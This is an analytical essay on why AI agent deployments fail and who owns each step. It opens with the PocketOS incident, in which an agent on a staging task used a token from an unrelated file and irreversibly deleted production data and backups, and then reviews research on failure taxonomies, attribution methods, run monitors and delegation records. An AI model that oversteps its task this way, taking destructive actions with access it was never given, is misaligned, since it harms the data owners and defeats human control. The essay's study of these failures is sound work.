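The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes before they go live. It found login details that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It used a token, a digital key for giving Railway commands, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked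 for every operation on the account. A single command deleted the volume, which held the live data and its backups, in nine seconds. Railway's programming interface (API) did not require confirmation.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and started rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data from backups it kept elsewhere. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026).

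Each company described the failure differently. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token, which had used an old route into the system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Crane blamed Cursor for guardrails that did not work, and blamed Railway even more for its design. In a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, he did accept one mistake, keeping a production key on a company computer. He compared the missing safeguards to airbags a driver has paid for that turn out not to exist. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was back, according to its *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

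In a longer Railway post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that customers could already create narrower tokens, including some limited to one project and one environment. But Railway conceded that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Customers also had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through Railway's website, but no time to undo deleting one through the API.

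Limiting the token to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. A token limited to staging should have failed on the live volume, but PocketOS needed the token for its web domains. If those belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to the live environment and might still have allowed the deletion. The safest token would have allowed only domain changes. Crane complained that Railway did not offer limits by operation, and the only fine-grained permissions Abdelwahab describes are for outside applications that connect through a customer's login.

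Railway also had a warning eleven days earlier, when a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same API command and lost live data. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, that the documentation said so, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. At least one person at Railway therefore knew about this difference and about a customer who had lost data because of it. The customer said that choosing the wrong volume was their own mistake, which supports the view that the design was dangerous for people as well as agents.

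For the step of making sure that someone really intends to delete a live volume, the conditions of ownership were spread across three companies:

| | Duty | Authority | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, for its own data and keys | Could cancel the token, but not change Railway's API | Did not know how much the token allowed |
| Railway | Disputed, since it treated a valid token as the customer's own command | Could add a delay or a confirmation | Already had a delay on its website |
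| Cursor | Arguable, since it advertised guardrails against destructive commands | Could block commands sent through its own software | Unclear, since its guardrails did not stop this one |

Railway was the best placed of the three, because it could delay a deletion without knowing anything about PocketOS's business and had already built that delay for another part of its product.

A better-reasoning model would also have prevented this loss. PocketOS had asked for a routine task in staging, and the agent went well beyond that by using a key from an unrelated file. It could have asked, or checked which environments used the volume. Crane emphasizes the agent's later "confession" that it had guessed and broken its rules. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. One of the rules the agent quoted was also narrower than the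 confession implies. It forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and did not mention databases.

Crane's best point is that PocketOS could not have avoided the problem that day by following the advice to use a better model, because it was already paying for what he considered the best one available. Railway could have changed its API at any time, and it did so within a week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) records that customers can now undo a deletion made through the API for 48 hours. That would have been long enough for PocketOS, since Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A company that does not notice a missing volume for three days would still lose its data, so somebody has to be responsible for watching for deletions.

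## Whether ownership or reasoning explains more failures

Either a more careful agent or a delay on deletions would have saved PocketOS's data, and a handful of incidents cannot show which kind of remedy would help more often. The claim that many failures come from unowned steps, and not from bad reasoning, needs evidence from larger numbers of runs. It rests on three premises:

1. Many failed runs contain an ownership defect.
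2. Repairing the defect prevents many of these failures, even with the same model.
3. A better model alone would not have prevented them.

The argument depends on all of its premises. A shop may have nobody checking returns and still lose money only because its agent misreads prices, so finding a defect in a failed run does not prove that the defect caused the failure. If a better model would have prevented the failure just as well as an owner would, there is no particular reason to blame the lack of an owner. The second and third premises correspond to the two changes in the swap test.

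### How many failed runs contain an ownership defect

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures built from the traces of agents working in teams. Six experts studied about 150 traces and identified 14 types of failure. A language model then applied these labels to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for running teams of agents. The tasks were mostly programming and mathematics, and more than half of the runs used GPT-4 or a variant of it. The model's labels agreed fairly well with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

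MAST places 44% of the labels under system design, 32% under misalignment between agents and 24% under verification. These categories do not separate coordination problems from the limits of the model. System design includes repeating a step needlessly, and misalignment includes acting against one's own reasoning. These two modes make up 29% of the labels, and a weak model could produce either of them in a well-designed team. The categories therefore do not support the claim, repeated in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than the limits of the model. The 79% is the sum of the first two figures in the widely quoted split of 42%, 37% and 21%, which comes from an earlier version of MAST.

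Regrouping the failure modes by how closely they resemble an ownership failure gives lower figures. The grouping below is a judgment and is not part of MAST.

| Failure modes | Share of labels | Could it be an ownership failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying a role, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, missing or incomplete checks | 12.45% | Often, if nobody clearly had the duty |
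| Not recognising when to stop, not asking for clarification, stopping too early | 25.40% | Yes, if nobody had decided who ends the work or when to ask |
| Checking incorrectly | 9.10% | Less likely, since someone was checking |
| Disobeying the task, repeating steps, drifting off the task, acting against one's own reasoning | 48.10% | Seldom, since the agent usually had what it needed |
| Losing or restarting the conversation | 5.00% | Seldom, since the cause is usually in the software |

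Ownership failures make up about 12% of the labels if only the first row counts, and about 38% if the second row counts too. The labels leave out the facts needed to tell which figure is closer. Suppose a team carries on long after finishing its task. MAST uses the same label whether no agent had the job of declaring the work finished, which is an ownership defect, or the instructions gave an agent that job and a stopping rule and the agent made a mistake.

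Even 12% may be too high. ChatDev, one of the frameworks, imitates a software company, with agents playing executives, programmers, reviewers and testers. It produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although the program did not follow the rules of chess. MAST counts this as incomplete verification, but the step had assigned reviewers. Cemri and colleagues found that many such checkers do only superficial checks even when told to be thorough.

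The misalignment label has a similar weakness. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) re-examined 242 of the traces with this label, hoping to turn them into test questions about what one agent should have understood about another. Only 39 clearly showed an agent failing to take account of a partner's role, knowledge or intentions. The strict criteria required each trace to yield a question with a clear answer, so they will have excluded some genuine cases. Ishfaq and Melo had already set aside 258 traces of mathematics problems in which the "partner" was a program that only ran code.

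MAST also concentrated on failures that better design could fix, so it was likely to find many of them. But its tasks involved no warehouse, customer or payment firm, and a trace in which every agent acts sensibly on an outdated record might receive no failure label. MAST may therefore overstate ownership failures among agents and miss those between an agent and the organisations around it.

Bug reports show a different pattern. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source projects. The largest group, 155 faults, was in supporting infrastructure, such as incompatible software packages. Another 86 were in what the paper calls reasoning and control, but 48 of these concerned the connection to the language model, such as a wrong file path or an outdated command. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%)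 and changes in outside software that a project depends on (21.9%).

Shah and colleagues conclude that failures often begin where parts that change independently must stay compatible. Some of these will be ownership failures, because two teams can each assume the other is watching for changes. But a maintainer who is responsible for keeping up with a library can also miss an update. Bug trackers mostly record faults in code rather than an agent's bad decisions, and only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications. Still, these figures suggest that a large share of failures may have little to do with either ownership or the model's reasoning.

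### Defects in runs that succeeded

An ownership defect is a more plausible cause if failed runs contain it more often than successful ones. In a small comparison by Cemri and colleagues, missing or incomplete checks appeared in 10% of ChatDev's successful runs and 10% of its failed ones. In MetaGPT, which also simulates a software company, they appeared in 16.7% of successful runs and 5.6% of failed ones. Failure to recognise that the task was finished appeared only in failed runs. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 30 runs per framework, so a single run could change the results noticeably. Counting missing checks only in failed runs hides the cases where the work happened to be right and the missing check did no harm.

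Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They studied debates in which several agents answer the same question and respond to one another over several rounds. The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
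| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing to the end | 8% | 60% |

Teams that succeeded made as many reasoning errors as teams that failed but corrected them more often, which is some of the best evidence for the first premise. Part of this contrast is close to true by definition, though, since a team that keeps a wrong framing to the end will usually give a wrong answer. When every agent agrees too early, the cause may also be each agent's poor judgment rather than the lack of an owner for the final decision.

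### Repairs that keep the same model

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair ChatDev without changing its model, GPT-4o. The agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before settling everything with the chief executive. Cemri's team rewrote the role descriptions so that only the more senior agent could end a conversation, and told reviewers to look for unusual cases specific to the task. Success rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In a second redesign, work continued until the agent playing chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds, and success reached 40.6%.

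These gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points come from only 32 tasks. The number of working programs rose from 8 to 11 with the first redesign and to 13 with the second, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The second redesign also gave the agents more attempts, which might have helped regardless of which agent had the final say. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the same two changes raised success only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%. Even with the better redesign, 19 of the 32 programs still failed.

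In a better-controlled test, agents built with the AG2 framework worked through 200 mathematics problems six times. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy from 84.25% to 88.83% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 84.75% to 85.50%, which could have been chance. Keeping the original agents and giving them clearer instructions, including a list of verification steps, raised accuracy by about five points with either model. Written instructions to check the work therefore did at least as well as a separate agent assigned to check it.

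Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested control over a shared limit more directly. One agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third checked it, and together they were allowed to run 20 commands. No agent controlled the total. The team exceeded the limit in all five ordinary runs, using about three times as many commands as allowed, and still exceeded it in four runs out of five when the agents could see the running count. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team stayed within the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall. Giving each agent a fixed share of the commands also worked.

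The agents that could see the count had nothing to stop them from spending more. A hard limit predictably prevented overspending, so the more useful result is that showing everyone the count did so little to prevent it, though five runs per condition is very few. Even with a hard limit, someone has to choose the limit and be accountable for it.

In another of Heng's tests, a change made by a customer-service agent was silently undone. When the harness only checked each action as the agent took it, agents almost never noticed the reversal and scored 0.07 on average. When the same model ran in a harness that checked for the reversal and sent one notice, the agent repeated the change in all 15 runs and scored 1.00. Heng works for an AI company, Tote AI, and the paper recommends this kind of harness.

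Naming a role achieves less by itself. Pitre and colleagues compared debates on the same questions, changing one feature at a time. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures, and a hierarchy made teams change their answers less often but didn't make them right more often. Letting agents look up evidence cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts. A role label gives an agent at most a duty, while access to evidence makes it more able to carry one out. The safety owner that worked best for Srinivasan and colleagues had a written specification and permission to change any file, and the I-PASS handoffs also changed what the receiving doctor knew.

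Written instructions were not enough for the calligraphy business behind *It's Not a Missing Rule* either. On 19 occasions its agents redid work that the firm had already settled, although the rules told them to search first. A person caught 14 of these cases, automatic checks caught five, and the written rules caught none. The firm later noted in a correction that its method could not detect cases where a rule had worked, because nothing went wrong in them. The count still suggests that an unenforced instruction is a poor final safeguard.

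### One agent or a team

If handoffs between agents cause failures, one remedy is to give a single agent the whole job. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' limitations and concluded that the effort of coordinating a team frequently cancels the benefit, but only two of those papers were mainly about coordination. Ishfaq and Melo cite older studies in which a simple pipeline, or taking the best of several attempts, did as well as a team at the same or lower cost.

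Such comparisons are hard to interpret because, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, a team often has more text to work from, more tool calls or longer conversations than the single agent. An apparent benefit of dividing the work may therefore come from the extra information. They tested five forms of coordination using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and prompt template, and had each forecast the answers to 100 prediction-market questions without searching the web. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They acknowledge that 100 questions were too few to distinguish similar designs, so the result does not show that coordination is unimportant.

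Heng reanalysed existing runs from TeamBench, a benchmark for agent teams, including some runs with a team member missing. Removing the planner or the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the full team did not differ significantly from a single agent with all the information, which suggests that the extra members helped partly because each knew something the others did not.

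In another experiment, Heng had agents match terms across several structured vocabularies. A single agent that saw all the material never wrongly joined two separate terms. When several agents each saw only part of it, their combined result contained this error in 9 of 40 tasks, and comparing the agents' work in pairs never revealed it. Checking the whole result removed all nine errors, but the repairs made the matches less accurate overall. Dividing the work had created a new step, checking that the pieces fitted together, which no agent could do from its own part alone.

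One agent with a full view can therefore avoid some ownership failures, because it has no handoffs to other agents. But the handoffs between the agent and the organisation remain. The shop's refund process had a single agent, and it still refunded a kettle that the warehouse did not have.

### What a better model cannot know

The strongest argument for the third premise is that reasoning cannot replace missing information. Heng gives this a precise form. Let *y* be what an agent can observe, *W*(*y*) all the situations that would look like *y*, and *C*(*x*) the acceptable actions in situation *x*. The agent can be certain of acting acceptably only if, for every *y* it might see,

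⋂ *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *x* in *W*(*y*)

To guarantee success, an agent needs at least one action that is acceptable in every situation that looks the same to it. The order record is marked "returned" whether or not the kettle is in the warehouse, but the agent should pay only if it is. If paying and refusing are the only choices, no model can guarantee the right one. When *k* situations look alike and each needs a different action, no strategy can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*.

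Heng tested this by giving an agent a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and asking which version was in effect. The agent solved all 40 tasks when it could see every change, but only between 12 and 17 when the last change was hidden and could have been any of three kinds, about the one-third expected from guessing. Reasoning for longer, adding a reviewer and taking a vote among five answers did not help significantly. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

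A follow-up tested Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller, weaker Haiku 5.5 on 80 new tasks. Both solved every task when told the missing fact. Without it, Opus solved 13 to 21, depending on the method, and Haiku solved at most six. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku assumed that the hidden change had made no difference. The refund agent made a similar assumption when it treated Monday's record as still true on Tuesday.

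This test leaves out an option that real agents often have, which is to hold the refund and ask the warehouse. That would be acceptable whether or not the kettle had arrived, and a better model is more likely to think of it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome, and that it waits for the user before consequential decisions. In the model's safety documentation, OpenAI also reports that it stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but the abilities they describe would weaken the third premise. That premise holds fully only where the agent has nobody to ask and no safe way to wait.

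### What better models have changed

Users' complaints offer some evidence of how agent failures have changed as models improved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, found 4,367 that described an agent failing to carry out a task as its user expected, and sorted the failures into a taxonomy of 23 categories called MANDATE. Adherence failures, such as ignoring an instruction or abandoning an agreed plan, fell from 31% to 21% of the failures reported. The share involving agents that kept running without progress, used too many resources or stopped too early rose over the same period.

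Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, and that people now give them larger tasks as a result. If so, better models removed many failures that had little to do with ownership, since an agent that ignores an explicit instruction has usually made its own mistake. The failures that became more common are harder to classify. For example, an agent that spends $200 repeating the same steps is reasoning badly, but perhaps nobody set a spending limit either.

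These figures do not show how much reasoning matters, because the study excluded pure capability failures, such as being unable to solve a programming problem. The figures are also shares, so one category can grow just because another shrinks. The Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common each failure is. When the researchers showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, the categories those users had encountered most often were not the ones reported most on Reddit. The 73 users also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so it is risky to rely on the user as the final check.

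For the calligraphy business, the mix of failures barely changed with newer models. Across three generations of Claude, 79.0%, 78.6% and 79.5% of the failures caught were cases where the agent had the relevant rule but did not recognise that it applied. The total number of failures may still have fallen, and the firm's rulebook was growing at the same time. When the firm replayed real failures, stronger models repeated them less often, though the improvement levelled off among the best models. Adding the relevant rule cut the strongest model's failure rate from 9% to 3%. These results suggest that stronger models and added rules both help, but the number of replays in each condition was small.

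### Changing the model and the design together

An experiment that varies both the model and the division of work can show whether the effect of one depends on the other. Cemri and colleagues published counts that allow a rough version of this comparison. They ran CodeLlama and the much stronger Qwen2.5-Coder on 100 programming tasks in both ChatDev and MetaGPT.

| Framework and model | All failure labels | Runs that missed the end of the task | Runs with missing or incomplete checks |
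|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, CodeLlama | 801 | 97 | 67 |
| ChatDev, Qwen | 293 | 94 | 16 |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 580 | 76 | 55 |
| MetaGPT, Qwen | 213 | 3 | 51 |

The first column shows the total across all labels. By this measure, the model mattered more than the framework. Using the stronger model cut the total by 63% in either framework, while moving from ChatDev to MetaGPT cut it by a little over a quarter with either model.

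The other columns support the ownership argument more. In ChatDev, the stronger model was almost as likely as the weaker one to miss the end of the task. Changing the framework alone helped somewhat, and changing both framework and model nearly eliminated the problem. For checks, the stronger model made a large difference in ChatDev, which has separate review and testing phases, but hardly any in MetaGPT, which relies more on standard procedures built into each role. The stronger model seems to have helped most where the process already provided for the step.

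Neither column isolates the effect of ownership, because the frameworks differ in many ways besides who does what. The gap between the two models is also much wider than that between a leading model today and its successor, so a company choosing between two strong models should expect a benefit smaller than 63% from switching.

In a travel-planning benchmark described by Albayaydh and colleagues, however, outside programs that checked the constraints improved results far more than stronger reasoning models did alone. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for only 0.6% of trips that had many constraints. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and combining them with the checking programs raised it to about 65%. Such programs work best when someone can write the constraints down exactly, as with a budget or a date. They would help less with a research report, where much of the difficulty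 is deciding which findings are important.

### The version of the claim that survives

The evidence does not show that most agent failures come from unowned steps. Even the generous count from MAST is below 40%, and a better model might also have prevented many of those failures. The evidence also does not show that ownership problems will disappear as models improve, since a model cannot act on a fact it has no way to learn.

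Giving a step to a party with the right information and the power to stop the action still prevents some failures that a better model cannot reliably prevent. These failures occur when an agent cannot see the fact that decides what it should do, or when several agents share a limit that none of them controls, as in the kettle refund and the overspent budget. They do not include cases where an agent ignores a clear instruction or misses the main finding in a report.

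No one knows how many failures in ordinary business come from steps without an owner. Benchmarks usually give an agent access to everything it needs, whereas a company's records, permissions and staff are spread over many departments. Ownership failures could therefore be more common at work than in MAST. To find out, a company could have two models process similar refunds, each with and without an owner for the return check, and compare how many go wrong.

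Such a trial would also have to vary each condition of ownership separately. Experiments so far have mostly changed who had information or the power to stop an action. They have hardly tested answerability, because an agent in a benchmark doesn't have to explain a failure to anyone afterwards.

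## Tracing a failure to a step and a party

Before anyone can answer for a failed run, somebody has to find out which step went wrong and who was behind it. Researchers call the first part of this search failure attribution. Most of them use the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Take a failed run and replace one agent's action with a correct one. Leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones to fit. If the run would now succeed, the original action was a decisive error. A run can contain several decisive errors, so the target is the earliest:

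*t*\* = min { *t* : the run failed, but would have succeeded with step *t* corrected }

### Cause, symptom and owner

The trace of the kettle refund might have six entries. The agent reads the customer's message (1), looks up the policy (2), gets the answer "returned" from the order tool (3), pays £60 (4), thanks the customer for sending the kettle back (5) and closes the case (6).

The decisive step is the order tool's answer, because the agent would have refused the refund if it had seen the warehouse's current record. The last visible error is the thank-you message, which is false but cost the shop nothing. In the original story, nobody had the duty to prevent the loss. If the shop had told its returns manager to set up a check on every return and she never did, she would own the failure, even though the trace would not mention her.

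The result also depends on which steps a method covers. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers only a model's actions, so it would exclude the order tool's answer. The search would end at the payment, because holding the money would have prevented the failure. The method would then attribute the failure to the agent, even though its decision was reasonable given the information it had.

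Much of the technical work goes into separating causes from symptoms. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty "downstream contamination". A plausible but wrong input to a tool, such as a mistyped order number, can set off error messages and retries that look much worse than the original mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the final symptom and adds rules for recurring disputes, such as whether a bad result is the fault of the agent that wrote the plan or the one that carried it out. *CoLFA* (2026) also discounts mistakes that a later step corrected.

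None of these methods checks who owned the step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention and defines the "responsible agent" as whichever one acted at the decisive step. This definition covers causal responsibility but not role responsibility, so a method can name the right agent every time without identifying who had the duty to prevent the failure.

### How well experts and models find the step

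Zhang's team collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program generated 126 of the systems, one for each question, and their runs had at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and some had more than 100 steps.

Three experts divided up the runs and named the agent at fault, the step and the reason. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. The three discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed, then checked one another's work. Because the final labels are a consensus, they do not measure how often experts working separately would pick the same step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging which mistake was the most serious can be subjective. The experts also did not rerun the tasks with the mistake corrected, so they had to imagine what would have happened.

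Zhang's team then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs when given the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when given one step at a time. Random guessing would have found the step 11.6% of the time. On the longest runs, step accuracy was close to zero. The methods were more useful across many runs, because they all correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that most often made the decisive error.

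Scores have risen a great deal since then. For *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues put the question directly to recent models. Others built specialised methods:

- Deng and colleagues map which steps used which earlier results, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent comparing two film rankings left out *Demon Slayer*, although the table it was reading included the film. The method correctly chose this comparison over the wrong total that a later step reported.
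- Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, check whether each agent used the information it received faithfully. In their example, a program correctly names two towns, and the next agent misreads one of them.
- Jin and colleagues train a classifier on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a run. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also use a model's internal signals, but learn from failed runs in which nobody has labelled the faulty step.

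The table gives the share of runs in which each approach found the exact step.

| Approach | Generated systems (short runs) | Magentic-One (mostly longer runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o reading step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model for each set | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Guo and colleagues | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
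| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | 52.7% over both sets | |

Deng's method also named the right agent in 72.3% of runs. The approaches used different models and sometimes different subsets of the runs, so their order in the table means little. Judging by its percentages, Zheng's team tested the models on only 28 of the longer runs, and 39.3% is 11 of them. Liao's team reports beating the previous best on the Magentic-One runs by 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58. Overall, the best methods appear to find the exact step in about half of short runs and a little over a third of long ones.

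Better models probably account for much of the improvement, since Zheng's direct question did about as well as the specialised methods. But the method still matters when the model stays the same. GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 17.9% of runs when it simply read the whole log, and in 52.7% with Deng's method. Models may also contain relevant information that doesn't appear in their answers. In Zheng's study, Qwen 7B named the right step in 12.7% of short runs, while a simple classifier using its activations found it in 47.6%.

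Someone debugging an agent may only need to find the right part of the log. Deng's method came within three steps of the labelled step in 71.7% of runs, but the same model did so in 68.5% when given the whole log. Most of these runs had ten steps or fewer, so "within three steps" could cover most of a run.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose creators planted an error in each run. Jin's method found 91.4% of the planted errors after training on other runs from the same collection, and Deng's found 80.3% on a smaller selection. Planted errors seem much easier to find. GLM-5.2, which had found 17.9% of the natural errors by reading the whole log, found 69.7% of the planted ones the same way. Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of 811 planted Magentic-One runs, a stored log revealed the planted step, because it was the only step that did not match the log. They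 removed that log before testing. A shop's own failures will be natural ones, so the lower scores for natural errors are a better guide to what it can expect.

### When several steps share the cause

Suppose a refund agent looks up a £90 kettle instead of the £60 one the customer bought, and later sends the money to the wrong customer. Correcting only the price still pays the wrong person, and correcting only the customer still overpays by £30. Under Zhang's definition, the wrong price is the decisive error, because the analyst may also correct the later steps. Jin and colleagues define a decisive error by rerunning the system from the corrected step. If the rerun sends the money to the wrong customer again, neither mistake is decisive under this definition, so the failure has no root cause.

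In other cases, correcting either step would save the run. If one agent writes £90 and a second agent, whose only job is to check prices, lets it through, the first agent is responsible under the definition because its mistake came earlier. The rule tends to place blame on whoever made an error rather than whoever should have caught it, so it is a poor guide for a shop deciding where its checks are weak.

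*CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents in production, takes a more cautious approach. It recommends replaying a failure where feasible, changing the model, the written procedure and the tools one at a time. It also keeps a label for failures with multiple or unknown causes. The replay resembles the swap test but does not try a new owner. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also calls for running the altered version rather than only imagining it.

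*CARE* also explains that if a company blames the model for a broken tool, it may train the model to work around the tool and leave the fault in place. A reviewer using Guo's method could make a similar mistake in the kettle case. One of the method's labels for faulty use of information is adopting it without verification, and the reviewer could apply that label to the refund agent, although the agent had no means of verifying the record.

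### What a trace has to hold

Replaying a failure requires more than a transcript of the agent's messages. *CARE* collects the complete run, tool results, tool definitions, recent changes to them and the procedure in force at the time. To link a step to a party, the record must also show who authorised the action and under what limits.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. A log of only the model's output could easily omit the cause. Jarmak also distinguishes sending a command from storing its result. Suppose the payment firm sends £60, but the harness crashes before it saves the confirmation. The trace then shows a request but no record of payment, and a restarted agent may pay again. Giving each payment its own identifier lets the payment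 firm recognise the repeat.

Hu and colleagues argue that no one can assign responsibility for an agent's harm without "explicit provenance", meaning a record good enough for people to measure each party's contribution, trace it to verified events and interrupt a run before the harm is done. A log read only afterwards would not meet the last requirement. In preliminary experiments on four benchmarks, their monitors predicted failure from the early part of a run much better than chance.

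They consider the objection that such records cost money, slow down useful products and favour large companies. They answer that distrust hinders the adoption of agents more than going without records would help it, and cite public resistance to self-driving cars. That may be right for the industry as a whole, but it does not help a small company pay for the system.

### Signed delegation and agent identity

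A record is weak evidence if one party can act under another's name. At Bashi AI, an agent's approvals looked like the technical lead's because the agent used his account. A company could avoid this by giving each agent its own identity. The model's name is not enough to identify an agent, because thousands of identical copies may be running at once.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes an identifier for each agent, tied to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its requests with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In the shop, this could work as follows:

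1. The returns manager writes down what the agent may do and signs the document with her own private key.
2. The agent attaches this delegation to each payment request and signs the request with its key.
3. The payment tool checks both signatures, the amount, the dates and whether the manager has withdrawn her permission.
4. The tool pays or refuses, and the shop stores the request, the delegation and the result together.

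An invented record of the kettle payment might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | Refund agent 07, signed with its own key |
| Who authorised it? | The returns manager, in delegation 118, signed with her key |
| Under what limits? | £100 per refund and £2,000 a day, from 1 to 31 October 2026; the agent may not pass the authority on |
| On what inputs? | Order 4417, "returned", from a copy made at 02:00 on 6 October |
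| With which versions? | Order tool 3.2, refund policy 12, and the model and instructions then in use |
| What happened? | The payment firm confirmed a £60 payment at 14:12 on 6 October |

If someone later changes the limit from £100 to £1,000, the manager's signature will no longer match the document. She would also find it hard to deny authorising the agent. But the signature proves only that somebody used her key, not that she read the delegation or that the kettle was returned.

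*Who is the 'I' in AI?* also proposes fingerprinting the model and continuing to check its behaviour, to catch anyone who swaps in a different model behind a valid identifier. A shop that rents its model over the internet would need the developer's help to take such a fingerprint.

### A duty that nobody was given

With this record, the finance director could see within minutes that the agent had stayed within its authority and had relied on twelve-hour-old data. She would still not learn who should have confirmed the return, because the record lists only what happened and nobody confirmed it. To notice the missing step, she would need a separate list of the steps a refund should include and who had agreed to do each one.

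A formula from Hu and colleagues has the same limit. They make each party's share of responsibility proportional to

causal contribution × foreseeability

where foreseeability is 1 if a reasonably informed person in that party's role should have anticipated the harm, and 0 otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap and did not. A good trace helps to estimate the causal contribution. But what someone should have anticipated depends on what their role was, and a trace of the run cannot settle that.

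Hu and colleagues' own example shows the difficulty. An agent browsing the web types a badly aimed search, and their monitor estimates the risk of failure at that point as 0.51. They trace the search to the developer of a skill, an add-on that extends what the agent can do, because the developer failed to set limits on searching. The monitor's evidence shows a poor search, but not that the developer had a duty to prevent one. Hu and colleagues accept that people must decide and document each party's obligations before deployment. They also expect the parties to dispute how much each kind of responsibility should count, and want the weights written down so that others can challenge them.

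Good records can still help a company discover that a duty is missing. The shop could list every refund it paid on data more than an hour old and compare it with the warehouse's scans. If a tenth of those goods never arrived, the shop would know it needed a check, even if no single trace looked suspicious.

The records could also mislead an investigator about who owned the missing check. The returns manager's signature is on every refund, so she is the easiest person to blame for the kettle. Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only where control exists. The signature shows only that the manager allowed the agent to pay refunds of up to £100, not that she had any control over the order data.

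## Who can fairly be blamed

The returns manager's signature proves that she let the agent pay refunds, but that alone isn't enough for the finance director to blame her fairly for the lost £60. Fair blame usually requires control and knowledge. AI can weaken both, and some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed for certain harms.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the operator should expect.

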